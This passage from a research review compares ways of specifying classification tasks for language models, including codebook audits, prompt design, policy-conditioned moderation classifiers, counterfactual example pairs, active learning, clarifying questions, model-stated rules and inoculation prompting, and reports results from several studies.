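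This correction works if the expert labels are right. Halterman and Keith used a simulation to show what happens when the experts and the model use the same incomplete codebook. They generated sets of 10,000 artificial documents, each described by a few attributes instead of text. The complete codebook counts only peaceful protests, which make up 14.4 per cent of documents under their settings. Under the incomplete codebook, the experts and the model also count violent events, which make up another 5 per cent, for a total of 19.4 per cent. If the model also gets 10 per cent of its labels wrong at random, it labels 25.6 per cent of documents as protests. The correction brings this down to 19.4 per cent, which removes the effect of the random errors but still includes the violent events.

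The simulation itself estimated an effect. A peaceful protest raises some outcome, such as votes against the government, by 1 unit, and a violent event lowers it by 5. Halterman and Keith ran the simulation 250 times with a correction method designed for regression. A more accurate model made the estimates less variable, but with the incomplete codebook they stayed biased at every level of accuracy. The size of the bias follows from the settings. About 26 per cent of the documents labelled as protests are violent events, so the estimated effect comes out near

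0.74 × 1 + 0.26 × (−5) ≈ −0.54

and an effect that is really positive appears to be negative. (With the complete codebook, the same equations give about 1.29 instead of exactly 1, because violent events then lower the average among the non-protests.)

The example is more extreme than it looks, because the incomplete codebook counts every violent event as a protest, including those that meet none of the other conditions. If coders dropped only the ban on violence and kept the rest of the definition, the simulation's settings would imply an estimate of about 0.95, very close to the true effect. The simulation is still convincing on its main point, that no correction can repair a mistake built into the expert labels. The damage from an omitted clause depends on how many texts it affects and how different those texts are.

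### Tracing errors back to the codebook

A low score does not reveal whether the model, the codebook or the human labels are at fault. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, propose an audit to find out. It first picks out the categories with the worst scores or the most lopsided errors, then finds which other categories they are confused with. Researchers read five to ten of the affected texts for each pattern and give one of four verdicts:

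- the codebook has a clear rule and the model failed to apply it;
- the codebook is incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory, and clearer wording would fix it;
- the human label lacks support in the codebook, or similar texts have different labels;
- settling the case would take a new decision about what the concept means.

Only the second verdict leads to a revision, which the researchers then test on texts they have not used before.

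Tai and Li applied the audit to the codebook for political violence in Pakistan that Halterman and Keith had used in *Codebook LLMs*, with Llama-3.3-70B as the annotator. Of the 12 categories, the model did worst on OTHER, labelling only 42 per cent of its texts correctly and putting 30 per cent under ASSASSINATION. The original entry mostly described OTHER as whatever did not fit elsewhere. A clarification under ASSASSINATION covered any report of a body found with bullet wounds, although the definition required deliberate targeting. The revised entries reserve ASSASSINATION for reports that show the victim was singled out, and put reports of unexplained bodies under OTHER.

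The second codebook has four categories for statements European leaders make after summits: claiming credit, sharing credit, shifting blame and merely describing. One clarification classed statements that Europe "must" or "should" do something as descriptive, but under the general guidance leaders could claim credit for future actions. In the revision, such a statement is descriptive only if it credits nobody in particular. The table gives F1 on the unused texts, 1,045 about violence and 321 about summits.

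| Category | Entry revised? | Original codebook | Revised codebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTHER | yes | 0.429 | 0.535 |
| ASSASSINATION | yes | 0.746 | 0.779 |
| RIOT | no | 0.725 | 0.771 |
| All 12 violence categories | | 0.731 | 0.734 |
| Descriptive | yes | 0.623 | 0.605 |
| Sharing credit | no | 0.589 | 0.653 |
| Claiming credit | no | 0.709 | 0.748 |
| All 4 summit categories | | 0.651 | 0.679 |

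Clarifying the boundary of one category also helped the neighbouring categories, even where their own entries stayed the same. The average for the violence codebook hardly changed, partly because the model found even fewer of the government attacks on civilians (26 per cent, down from 33). Tai and Li had not revised that category because its human labels looked unreliable. Annotators had labelled near-identical reports of security forces destroying militants' hideouts sometimes as attacks on civilians and sometimes as attacks on combatants.

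Tai and Li diagnosed four problems with Llama and traced three to the codebooks, one to the human labels and none to a model ignoring a clear rule. Each diagnosis covers a whole pattern in the worst categories and is based on a few texts, so these counts do not show what share of all disagreements has each cause. The revisions were also meant to increase agreement with the existing labels, and Tai and Li caution that a higher F1 does not prove the new wording is closer to the intended concept.

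Other evidence also suggests that the summit codebook was incomplete. Tai and Li compare two published figures for agreement between human coders, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The original coders reached 0.78 after several rounds of training, while independent coders who had only the released text reached about 0.43. The first team had probably settled many cases in discussion without writing down the results.

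A clarification can also help one model and hurt another. With Gemma 4 31B as the annotator, the main problem in the summit texts was joint credit, where a leader praises both the home government and the EU. Tai and Li added a rule that such statements count as sharing credit, which raised Gemma's F1 for that category by 0.044. The same rule lowered Llama's by 0.029, and its average over the four categories by 0.035, because Llama applied it too widely. The effects differed because the two models had resolved the original gap in different ways.

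Fine-tuning does not necessarily fill such gaps either. On the 573 development texts about violence, a fine-tuned Mistral-7B had a higher weighted F1 than Llama with the revised codebook (0.784 against 0.748), but it scored much lower on the OTHER category (0.232 against 0.569). The texts in a leftover category may have too little in common for a model to learn the category from examples.

### Human coders and the same ambiguities

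If a codebook doesn't settle how to label some cases, people should disagree about them too. Nakamura and colleagues took one yes-or-no concept from each of 14 published political science studies, such as moral rhetoric in party manifestos, and drew 100 texts per study. The three researchers, all doctoral students, labelled the texts without discussing them. Thirteen language models labelled the same texts using the same codebooks.

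In the seven studies where the human coders agreed more, their average alpha was 0.61, and the models' agreement with them ranged from 0.47 to 0.64. In the other seven, the human average was 0.28 and the models' range was 0.29 to 0.44. Both ranges leave out Mistral-7B, the oldest model, which did worse. The models also had trouble with the texts that the coders found hard. In the first group of studies, a model matched a given coder's label about 89 per cent of the time when the other two coders agreed, and 66 per cent when they did not.

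Specialists also disagreed more often on the texts where the models disagreed most. Five specialists labelled texts from two of the studies, ten on which the models agreed most and ten on which they agreed least. The specialists agreed with one another 93 per cent of the time on the first ten and 60 per cent on the second.

These results could reflect an unclear codebook or unclear texts, and a further test comes closer to separating the two. One of the least reliable tasks was deciding whether advice to American leaders during Cold War crises concerned an adversary's politics or its military. Nakamura and colleagues wrote a more detailed codebook with explicit inclusions, exclusions and guidance for mixed cases, and everyone relabelled the same texts. Agreement between the human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the coders, several at 0.54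 to 0.64, but Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B did worse with the longer instructions.

The human coders may have improved partly because one of the three wrote the new codebook and all three had seen the texts before. The models had no memory of the first round, so their improvement is better evidence that the new wording helped, although a model will also agree more with coders who have become more consistent. This was a single task, chosen because its codebook was unclear.

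Project leaders can also look for gaps in the instructions before the main labelling starts. *In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2022) describes a three-stage procedure for paid online workers who label images. First, workers search for images whose correct label is unclear under the instructions, and give each a short tag naming the problem. If the task is to decide whether a picture shows a dog, for example, a worker might submit a picture of a toy dog. The person who set the task then decides some of these cases and adds the decisions to the instructions as labelled examples, tags or both. Finally, other workers label images using the revised instructions, which improved accuracy in the study. The decided cases are disambiguating examples, chosen by people who had noticed that two readings were possible, and a tag such as "toy dog" extends the decision to similar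 pictures.

### Adding detail to a working prompt

Many applied studies skip the diagnosis and only compare prompts. In *Navigating the Prompt Space*, Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim (2026) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort the titles of US congressional bills into policy topics. They tested every combination of three additions to the prompt: a description of each topic, short notes on tricky points, and labelled examples. One note concerned abortion bills, which the official codebook places under civil rights but the models often placed under health. A reader would be unlikely to guess this convention from the label names. The description of civil rights mentions abortion rights, but near the end of a long list.

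The first addition to a bare list of topics brought most of the improvement. Further additions usually helped only a little, and some lowered the score. Results also changed with the number of titles in each prompt. In more than half of the combinations, some larger batch was more accurate than sending one title at a time.

Nakamura and colleagues ran a larger comparison of this kind. They split their prompts into six components and tried all 64 combinations on seven open models. Explicit rules for answering yes or no raised agreement with the human labels by about 3.1 percentage points on average. A list of alternative phrases for the label added 1.6 points, assigning the model a role added 1.3, and defining the topic added only 0.6. The yes-or-no rules largely restate the definition, so in half of the prompts the definition repeated information that the model already had. Its small effect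 therefore doesn't show that the concept's meaning hardly mattered.

A detailed description can also miss what the task requires. In *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification*, Proboszcz and Cichosz (2026) compared six prompts on four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used abstracts from 15 reviews of drug research, in which experts had decided whether each article deserved further reading. The table gives the average Matthews correlation coefficient.

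| Length of the prompt | Instructions, then the abstract alone | Direct question placed with the abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.131 | 0.163 |
| Medium | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Long | 0.139 | 0.164 |

Placing a direct question next to the abstract helped more than lengthening the prompt. The longer prompts described the model's role and the general purpose of the task, but none contained the criteria the experts had used. The experts had rejected articles for reasons such as the wrong population or study design, while the prompts asked only whether an article was relevant and of high quality. Proboszcz and Cichosz report that mentioning quality, the one addition that concerned the experts' criteria, had improved the results in preliminary trials.

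Examples that resembled the new abstract gave the models some of the missing information, as Mishra and colleagues also found. The area under the precision-recall curve is higher when a model ranks the articles to include above the others. It was 0.363 without examples, 0.357 with three random examples, and between 0.468 and 0.476 with the three most similar. A random forest, a conventional learning method trained on the labelled abstracts, still did better, reaching about 0.55 after tuning.

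Comparisons like these can help in choosing a prompt, but like the training experiments, they do not show why a prompt scored higher. In a second task, Gunes and colleagues had models sort survey answers into emotional and neutral ones, and the added note described roughly how common each label should be. A gain from that note would not show whether the model understood "emotional". Tai and Li's method of tracking specific confusions comes closer to identifying the cause.

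### Moderation policies that change

Online platforms need classifiers for posts that break their rules, and the rules change often. A conventional moderation classifier learns from posts that people labelled under the old policy, not from the policy itself, so a new rule means collecting new labels and training again. A model that takes the policy as input along with each post avoids this delay, as long as it follows the policy as written.

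In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that classify content under a written policy supplied by the user, reasoning about both before giving a decision. In OpenAI's main test, each input came with several policies at once and counted as correct only if the model got every one of them right. Both models did better than the general-purpose gpt-5-thinking but got fewer than half of the inputs fully right. OpenAI acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate on complex risks, and that reasoning about every post is slow and expensive. Seeing which clause the model cites in its reasoning can help moderators find gaps in a policy, although that clause may not have determined the decision.

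In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a much smaller model, with 9 billion parameters. Their main idea is to show the model the same content under policies that require opposite labels. Suppose a post insults a politician's intelligence. A policy against all personal insults forbids it, while a policy against attacks on ethnic or religious groups allows it. A model that ignores the policy will get one of these two training cases wrong, however well it knows the post. The models that Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned could learn their training labels without using the codebook, because those labels all followed the same one.

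Chakrabarti and colleagues report that CoPE equalled or exceeded the accuracy of much larger models in seven areas of harmful content. Most hate-speech policies give most posts the same label, so high accuracy is weak evidence that the model uses the policy text. A stricter test would use a policy written after training ended and score only the posts whose labels differ from those under earlier policies.

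## Comparisons with other ways of settling the task

Instead of writing a better description, a user whose classifier has learned the wrong rule could label more telling examples, answer questions from the learner, or read the rule the learner has inferred and correct it. Researchers have tested all of these steps except a person correcting the inferred rule. They usually compared a remedy with randomly chosen examples, and only two of the studies below include a comparison with written instructions.

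### Pairs that differ in one respect

In the pizza case, suppose the user copies the best-pizza review, adds "and it cost four dollars", and labels the new version B. Both versions mention pizza and praise it, so the pizza rule and the opinion rule would label both A, and the edited review eliminates both rules. The user did not have to know that either rule was a candidate, because the pair eliminates any rule based only on what the edit left unchanged. It does not eliminate rules based on a side effect of the edit. For example, the new version is also longer, and "B means more than eight words" fits all three labels.

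In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had online workers make such edits to film reviews. The workers reversed the sentiment of each review, with instructions to keep the text coherent and change nothing unnecessary. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a support vector machine (SVM), which here classifies reviews by weighing individual words, and for BERT, a pretrained language model.

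| Training reviews | SVM, original reviews | SVM, edited reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| About 3,400 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| About 19,000 originals | 87.8 | 60.9 | 93.2 | 88.3 |
| 1,707 originals and their edited versions | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |

The SVM trained on original reviews scored no better than chance on edited ones. It had learned that words such as "horror" indicate a negative review and "romantic" a positive one. The editors left such words in place, so in the combined data "horror" occurs equally often in both classes and no longer predicts the label. Adding one edited version of each original corrected this far more than training on eleven times as many ordinary reviews. BERT needed much less correction, probably because its pretraining had already included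 texts in which these associations fail.

The same editors produced the edited reviews for both training and testing, which favours the models trained on pairs. BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77 per cent of the time, so the edits left traces. But training on pairs also helped on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and Twitter posts, where it beat training on the same number of originals in 14 of 15 comparisons, by between 0.5 and 16.8 points.

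Kaushik and colleagues paid $0.65 per edit, and each edit took about five minutes. At that rate, editing every training review once takes about 142 hours and costs about $1,110. Somebody also had to describe the task to the editors first. The pairs of original and edited reviews were then a way to supply the content of that description to a classifier that could not take a description as input. A language model may be able to do the editing instead. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) generated looser rewrites automatically, and in some settings classifiers trained on these did better than classifiers trained on hand-edited reviews.

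### When more examples lower accuracy

Language models sometimes do worse, on average, when given another correctly labelled example, which an ideal learner never does. Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025), in *The Few-shot Dilemma*, asked seven models to classify software requirements as functional (what the program should do) or non-functional (how fast, secure or usable it should be). Each prompt named the classes and included 0 to 160 examples, chosen because they shared distinctive words with the requirement being classified.

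On the larger of two datasets, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B reached their best scores with about 5 to 20 examples and then gradually declined, which Tang and colleagues call over-prompting. However, DeepSeek-V3 levelled off, Mistral-7B kept improving, and the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, got worse from the start. The decline may come partly from the quality of the later examples, which are less relevant because the closest matches go into the prompt first. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, and newer ones may handle long prompts better.

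A second result is more directly about ambiguity. GPT-4o had a weighted F1 of only 0.76 when assigning requirements to 12 narrower classes. Tang and colleagues suspected that the labels followed an outdated version of an international standard for software quality. After they relabelled the data to fit the current version, GPT-4o reached 0.905, the highest of the seven models, and all the models needed fewer examples to reach their peak. This would make sense if examples mainly have to show where the annotators' meaning of a label differs from its usual meaning. However, the relabelling also merged the 12 classes into nine, which in itself made the task easier.

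### Optimising the instruction or the examples

A user with some labelled data can have a program search for a better prompt. *Teach Better or Show Smarter?* (Wan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compares searching for better instructions with searching for better examples. It covers more than 20 difficult tasks, mostly in reasoning, with a fifth of each task's data set aside to score candidate prompts. To improve the instructions, a stronger model criticised and rewrote them. To improve the examples, the program tried different sets of three questions that the model being prompted had already answered correctly, with its reasoning included.

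| Prompt | PaLM 2 | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Generic instruction, no examples | 60.3% | 75.1% |
| Best optimised instruction, no examples | 68.1% | 80.4% |
| Generic instruction, three random examples | 66.9% | 80.0% |
| Generic instruction, best three examples | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| Best combination of the two | 77.3% | 85.0% |

Optimising the examples helped more than optimising the instruction. Which examples were used also mattered more than how many. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 80.4 per cent when the prompt included every correctly answered question, about three points lower than with only the best three questions.

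Combining instructions and examples raised PaLM 2's average by 17.0 points in Wan and colleagues' tests, less than the 20.4 points that the separate gains of 7.8 and 12.6 add up to. These averages do not support their description of the combination as greater than the sum of its parts. Instructions and examples seem to have supplied some of the same information. In one case the overlap was direct, because the best instruction for a task on the order of adjectives contained several worked examples, which the rewriting model had copied from its list of past errors. The full instruction scored 84.5 per cent, the examples alone 80.5, and the instruction without them 71.0.

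The comparison is weaker evidence about task ambiguity than it appears from the table. The starting instruction, "Let's think step by step", doesn't describe a task, and most of the questions are clear without a description. In one task, the model has to work out from a chain of statements who is telling the truth. The question was already clear, but three good examples raised the score from 55 to 97 per cent by showing a way to work through the chain. For spotting sarcasm, the best examples showed answers without any reasoning and raised the score from 73 to 87 per cent. Examples may not have the same advantage when a user wants to convey an unusual definition of a category.

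### Letting the learner choose the texts

In active learning, the learner picks which texts the user labels next. The simplest method is to pick the text whose most likely label has the lowest probability under the model. If a model gives similar weight to two rules, it should be least certain about texts on which they disagree, so the method should find examples that distinguish the rules without anyone having to list the rules.

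Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, tested active learning, in which the model selects the examples to be labelled, on three image datasets and one text dataset. Among the image datasets, the gain was largest on pictures of land birds and water birds. In training, 95 per cent of the birds appear against their usual background, so a model could classify most of the pictures by either bird type or background. The model selected the mismatched pictures for labelling far more often than chance.

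| Data | Labels saved (random ÷ active) | Gain in accuracy with equal labels |
|---|---|---|
| Birds on land or water | 5 times | 11 points |
| Animals in camera traps | 1.8 times | 9 points |
| People near trees or buildings | 1.6 times | 2 points |
| Amazon reviews (star rating) | 1.3 times | 1 point |

Active learning only slightly reduced the number of labels needed on text. The Amazon data had no built-in pair of competing rules, only reviewers and product types that were rare in training, so active learning had less ambiguity to resolve. It still selected more reviews of rare products, although the data did not mark the product type. The model used in the bird experiment benefited from active learning only if it had been pretrained. Otherwise, active learning made no difference or made the model worse.

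Low confidence can also come from an unclear text, and labelling a garbled review gives the learner no information about the rule. A model with a strong default, meanwhile, may be confident on the texts it should ask about. In experiments by Si and colleagues, some models followed sentiment on nearly every text where sentiment and the alternative rule gave different labels.

### Two classifiers trained to disagree

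Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, avoid both problems by training several classifiers that share one network and differ only in their final layers, called heads. The classifiers are all trained to fit the labelled examples, but also to make predictions on unlabelled texts that are unrelated to one another.

The choice between sentiment and topic shows how this works. All the labelled texts are happy restaurant reviews, marked A, or angry hotel reviews, marked B. The user also has four unlabelled reviews, one of each kind. After successful training, the two heads would label them like this:

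| Unlabelled review | Head 1 (sentiment) | Head 2 (topic) |
|---|---|---|
| Happy, restaurant | A | A |
| Angry, hotel | B | B |
| Angry, restaurant | B | A |
| Happy, hotel | A | B |

The training penalty is the mutual information between the two columns, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's:

I = Σ p(a, b) × log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

Here p(a, b) is the share of reviews to which head 1 gives label a and head 2 gives label b, and the sum runs over all four combinations. In the table, each combination has a share of 1/4 and each head gives each label half of the time, so every logarithm is log₂(1) = 0 and the penalty is 0. If both heads had learned sentiment, only the combinations AA and BB would occur, each with a share of 1/2, and the penalty would be 2 × 1/2 × log₂(2) = 1 bit. Reversing one head's answers would not lower this penalty, because it would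 also be 1 bit if the two heads always disagreed.

The program next ranks the unlabelled reviews by how far the heads' predictions differ, and asks the user to label the top one. Suppose it is the angry restaurant review and the user answers A. Only head 2 predicted this, so the program keeps head 2, the topic classifier, and the task is settled with one label. A review picked at random would have had only an even chance of settling it, because the heads agree on two of the four. A garbled review would not reach the top of the list, since both heads' predictions for it would be equally uncertain.

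Lee and colleagues tested the method on text from MNLI, an inference dataset in which sentence pairs containing words such as "never" or "nobody" are often contradictions. They removed the exceptions from the training data, so that negation words predicted the label perfectly, and measured accuracy on the worst-scoring group of test pairs, such as contradictions without a negation word. Ordinary training scored 22.8 per cent, below the 33.3 per cent expected from guessing. Two established methods for avoiding misleading features reached about 40 per cent. The two-headed method reached 71.5 per cent, using 16 additional labels to choose between its heads.

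The established methods give extra weight to unusual training examples, but the training data here contained none. The comparison was also uneven because those methods had no access to the unlabelled texts. The multi-head method's main requirement is a set of unlabelled texts that includes cases where one feature appears without the other. If every unhappy customer in them also complains about prices, the heads have no texts on which to learn different predictions. The number of heads also matters. On images with four competing features, two heads recovered most of the features less well than four did, and people working on a real project rarely know how many rules are plausible.

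### Asking the user questions

In active learning, people supply only labels, but a language model can also be used to question them about the rule itself. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 interviewed people for five minutes and then predicted their answers to new cases. The 388 participants each worked on one of three topics: which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. People differ on all three, so GPT-4 could not rely on a standard answer.

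GPT-4 asked some participants to judge cases it had invented, such as an email address with an unusual subdomain. It asked others yes-or-no questions, and others open questions. Other participants wrote a short paragraph describing what they wanted. For articles, two more groups labelled existing news stories, chosen either at random or for variety.

Questions led to better predictions than the participants' own descriptions in 6 of 10 comparisons, and in 7 of 10 when the measure also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions did better on all three topics, though not significantly on the stolen-bread topic. On articles, questions also did significantly better than labelling news stories. Participants found answering questions no more demanding than writing a description, and often less so. With only 20 to 30 people for each method and topic, the study could not detect small differences.

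For email addresses, participants' descriptions made the predictions slightly worse than no information at all. The drop may be noise, but Li and colleagues found that some people had described rules they did not follow. One wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". That person had probably not thought of universities until they saw the example.

The interview transcript goes into the prompt, so the method still produces a written description of the task, but the model's questions help determine what the description covers. Human coders used to help in the same way by asking about unclear cases. But a question helps only if it concerns a case the user had overlooked, and five minutes of questions may not reach a rare case.

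### Having the model state its rule

A model can also turn the examples into a description for the user to check. Honovich, Shaham and colleagues (2022), in *Instruction Induction*, illustrate why checking may be needed with the sentence "The coffee is too hot" and the output "The, too, hot". The task could be to list the words containing the letter T or to list the three-letter words. If the user meant the letter T and the model writes "list the three-letter words", the user can see the mistake at once. To find it from outputs alone, the user would need a sentence for which the two rules give different outputs, such as "Tea tastes good", where the letter rule gives "Tea, tastes" and the length rule gives only "Tea".

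Honovich and colleagues gave models five input-output pairs from each of 24 simple tasks and asked them to infer the instruction behind the outputs. To score an instruction, they gave it to InstructGPT without the examples and measured how well the model did the task. Instructions written by people scored 66.4 on average, InstructGPT's own scored 43.6, and those of the base model GPT-3 scored 6.5. On 23 of the 24 tasks, at least four out of five annotators worked out the right instruction from five pairs. But these tasks were short and familiar, and Honovich and colleagues expect detailed annotation guidelines to be harder to recover.

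A reader would catch some of InstructGPT's errors. For a task that turns singular nouns into plurals, it wrote "Add 's' to the end of each word", which works for "cat" but not "child". For a task that turns words into their opposites, it wrote "Reverse the input". The study did not test whether people notice and correct such errors.

The rule a model states may also differ from the one it applies. Models tested in AmbiBench and by Liu and colleagues often failed to name the right rule even when many of their labels were correct. The scoring method used by Honovich and colleagues suggests that the user could correct the stated rule and have the model work from that statement alone. The model's earlier inference from the examples would then no longer matter, but the user would lose any information in the examples that the statement leaves out.

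### Describing the wrong rule during training

All the descriptions so far state the intended rule. In October 2025, two research groups showed that describing the unwanted rule can also help, as long as the description appears only during training. This method is called inoculation prompting.

In one test in *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict restaurant review scores from 0 to 4. They arranged the training data so that reviews mentioning ambiance always had a score of 3 or 4, and all others had a 0, 1 or 2. They reversed this relationship in the test data, so a model that had learned to look for ambiance would do badly.

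They then added the sentence "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews" to every training prompt and left it out at test time. The best of six versions of this sentence recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading feature. Even the worst version did much better than training normally and adding a corrective instruction at test time.

Control sentences that named food or shoe size instead of ambiance worked much worse. The sentence about shoe size has the same form and length as the one about ambiance, so the benefit must come from what the sentence means. The experiments with pattern-exploiting training had no such control.

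Wichers and colleagues offer a simple model of how this works. Let reliance be the extent to which a model uses the misleading feature. Then

reliance after training = reliance before + k × (reliance in the data − reliance before training, with the sentence in the prompt)

The first two terms are measured without the sentence, and k is the share of the training effect that remains once the sentence is removed. As an invented example, if reliance is 10 before training and 90 in the data, and k = 1, ordinary training without the sentence adds the full 80 points and the model ends at 90. If the sentence alone raises reliance to 70, training adds only 20 points, and the model ends at 30 when the sentence is removed. The formula therefore predicts that sentences with a stronger immediate effect protect better. In the review experiment, the correlation between immediate effect and protection was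 0.90.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) show the effect on two features that always occur together. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, often in capitals. When they included a sentence about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with normal lettering. The examples were the same both times, so the added sentence determined which feature the model kept. The experiment has the same structure as the ambiguous prompts in AmbiBench, although it is not a classification task.

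The user has to know the misleading feature in advance, which contrasting pairs do not require. The wording can also matter a lot. In a test on maths answers, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was right worked much better than telling it to "respond" as if it was. The sentence can also suppress something the user wants. When Wichers and colleagues trained a model on replies that were both empathetic and playful, asking for playfulness during training kept it from learning empathy as well as playfulness, apparently because playful replies tend to be empathetic. The same could happen with reviews if the misleading feature is closely tied to the intended one, as complaints about price are to negative opinions.

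### Costs, failures and rules that users cannot state

The table lists what each remedy asks of the user and how it most often goes wrong.

| Remedy | Cost to the user | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Task description | a few sentences, or a codebook | the user misstates the rule or leaves cases out |
| More random examples | labelling time | features that always occur together stay together; long prompts confuse some models |
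| Contrasting pairs | about five minutes per edited review | the edit also changes something else, such as length |
| Automatic prompt search | a labelled validation set and many model runs | the search improves the way of answering, not the choice of rule |
| Active learning | labels in several rounds, plus a pool of texts | the model is confident in the wrong rule |
| Disagreeing classifiers | a few labels, plus texts in which the features come apart | no classifier has learned the intended rule |
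| Clarifying questions | a few minutes of answers | the questions miss the case that matters |
| Rule stated by the model | reading and correcting a sentence | the stated rule is not the one the model applies |
| Inoculation prompting | one sentence, plus fine-tuning | the misleading feature is unknown, or tied to the intended one |

Labels work better than a description when users can recognise the right cases but cannot say what those cases have in common. A description from someone who often names the wrong rule is weak evidence, as the calculation in the theory section showed. If the same person's labels are usually right, their label on a text that two rules would classify differently is much stronger evidence, even if they cannot explain it. For example, the participant who accepted the ".edu" address gave a correct label and an incorrect rule within a few minutes.

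Irony and subjectivity are probably easier to recognise than to define, since labelled examples helped the models tested by Casanova and colleagues far more than a correct definition did. The definition may have been less informative than the examples, but readers also tend to agree more easily that a remark is ironic than on why it is.

Users who can label texts but cannot yet state their rule can still end up with a description if they write it last. They would label texts on which plausible rules disagree, have a model propose a rule that fits their labels, and test it on further cases. This order matters a good deal for a moderator who knows which insults go too far but has never had to define the limit, and less for the sentence about prices, which its writer could state without seeing any reviews.
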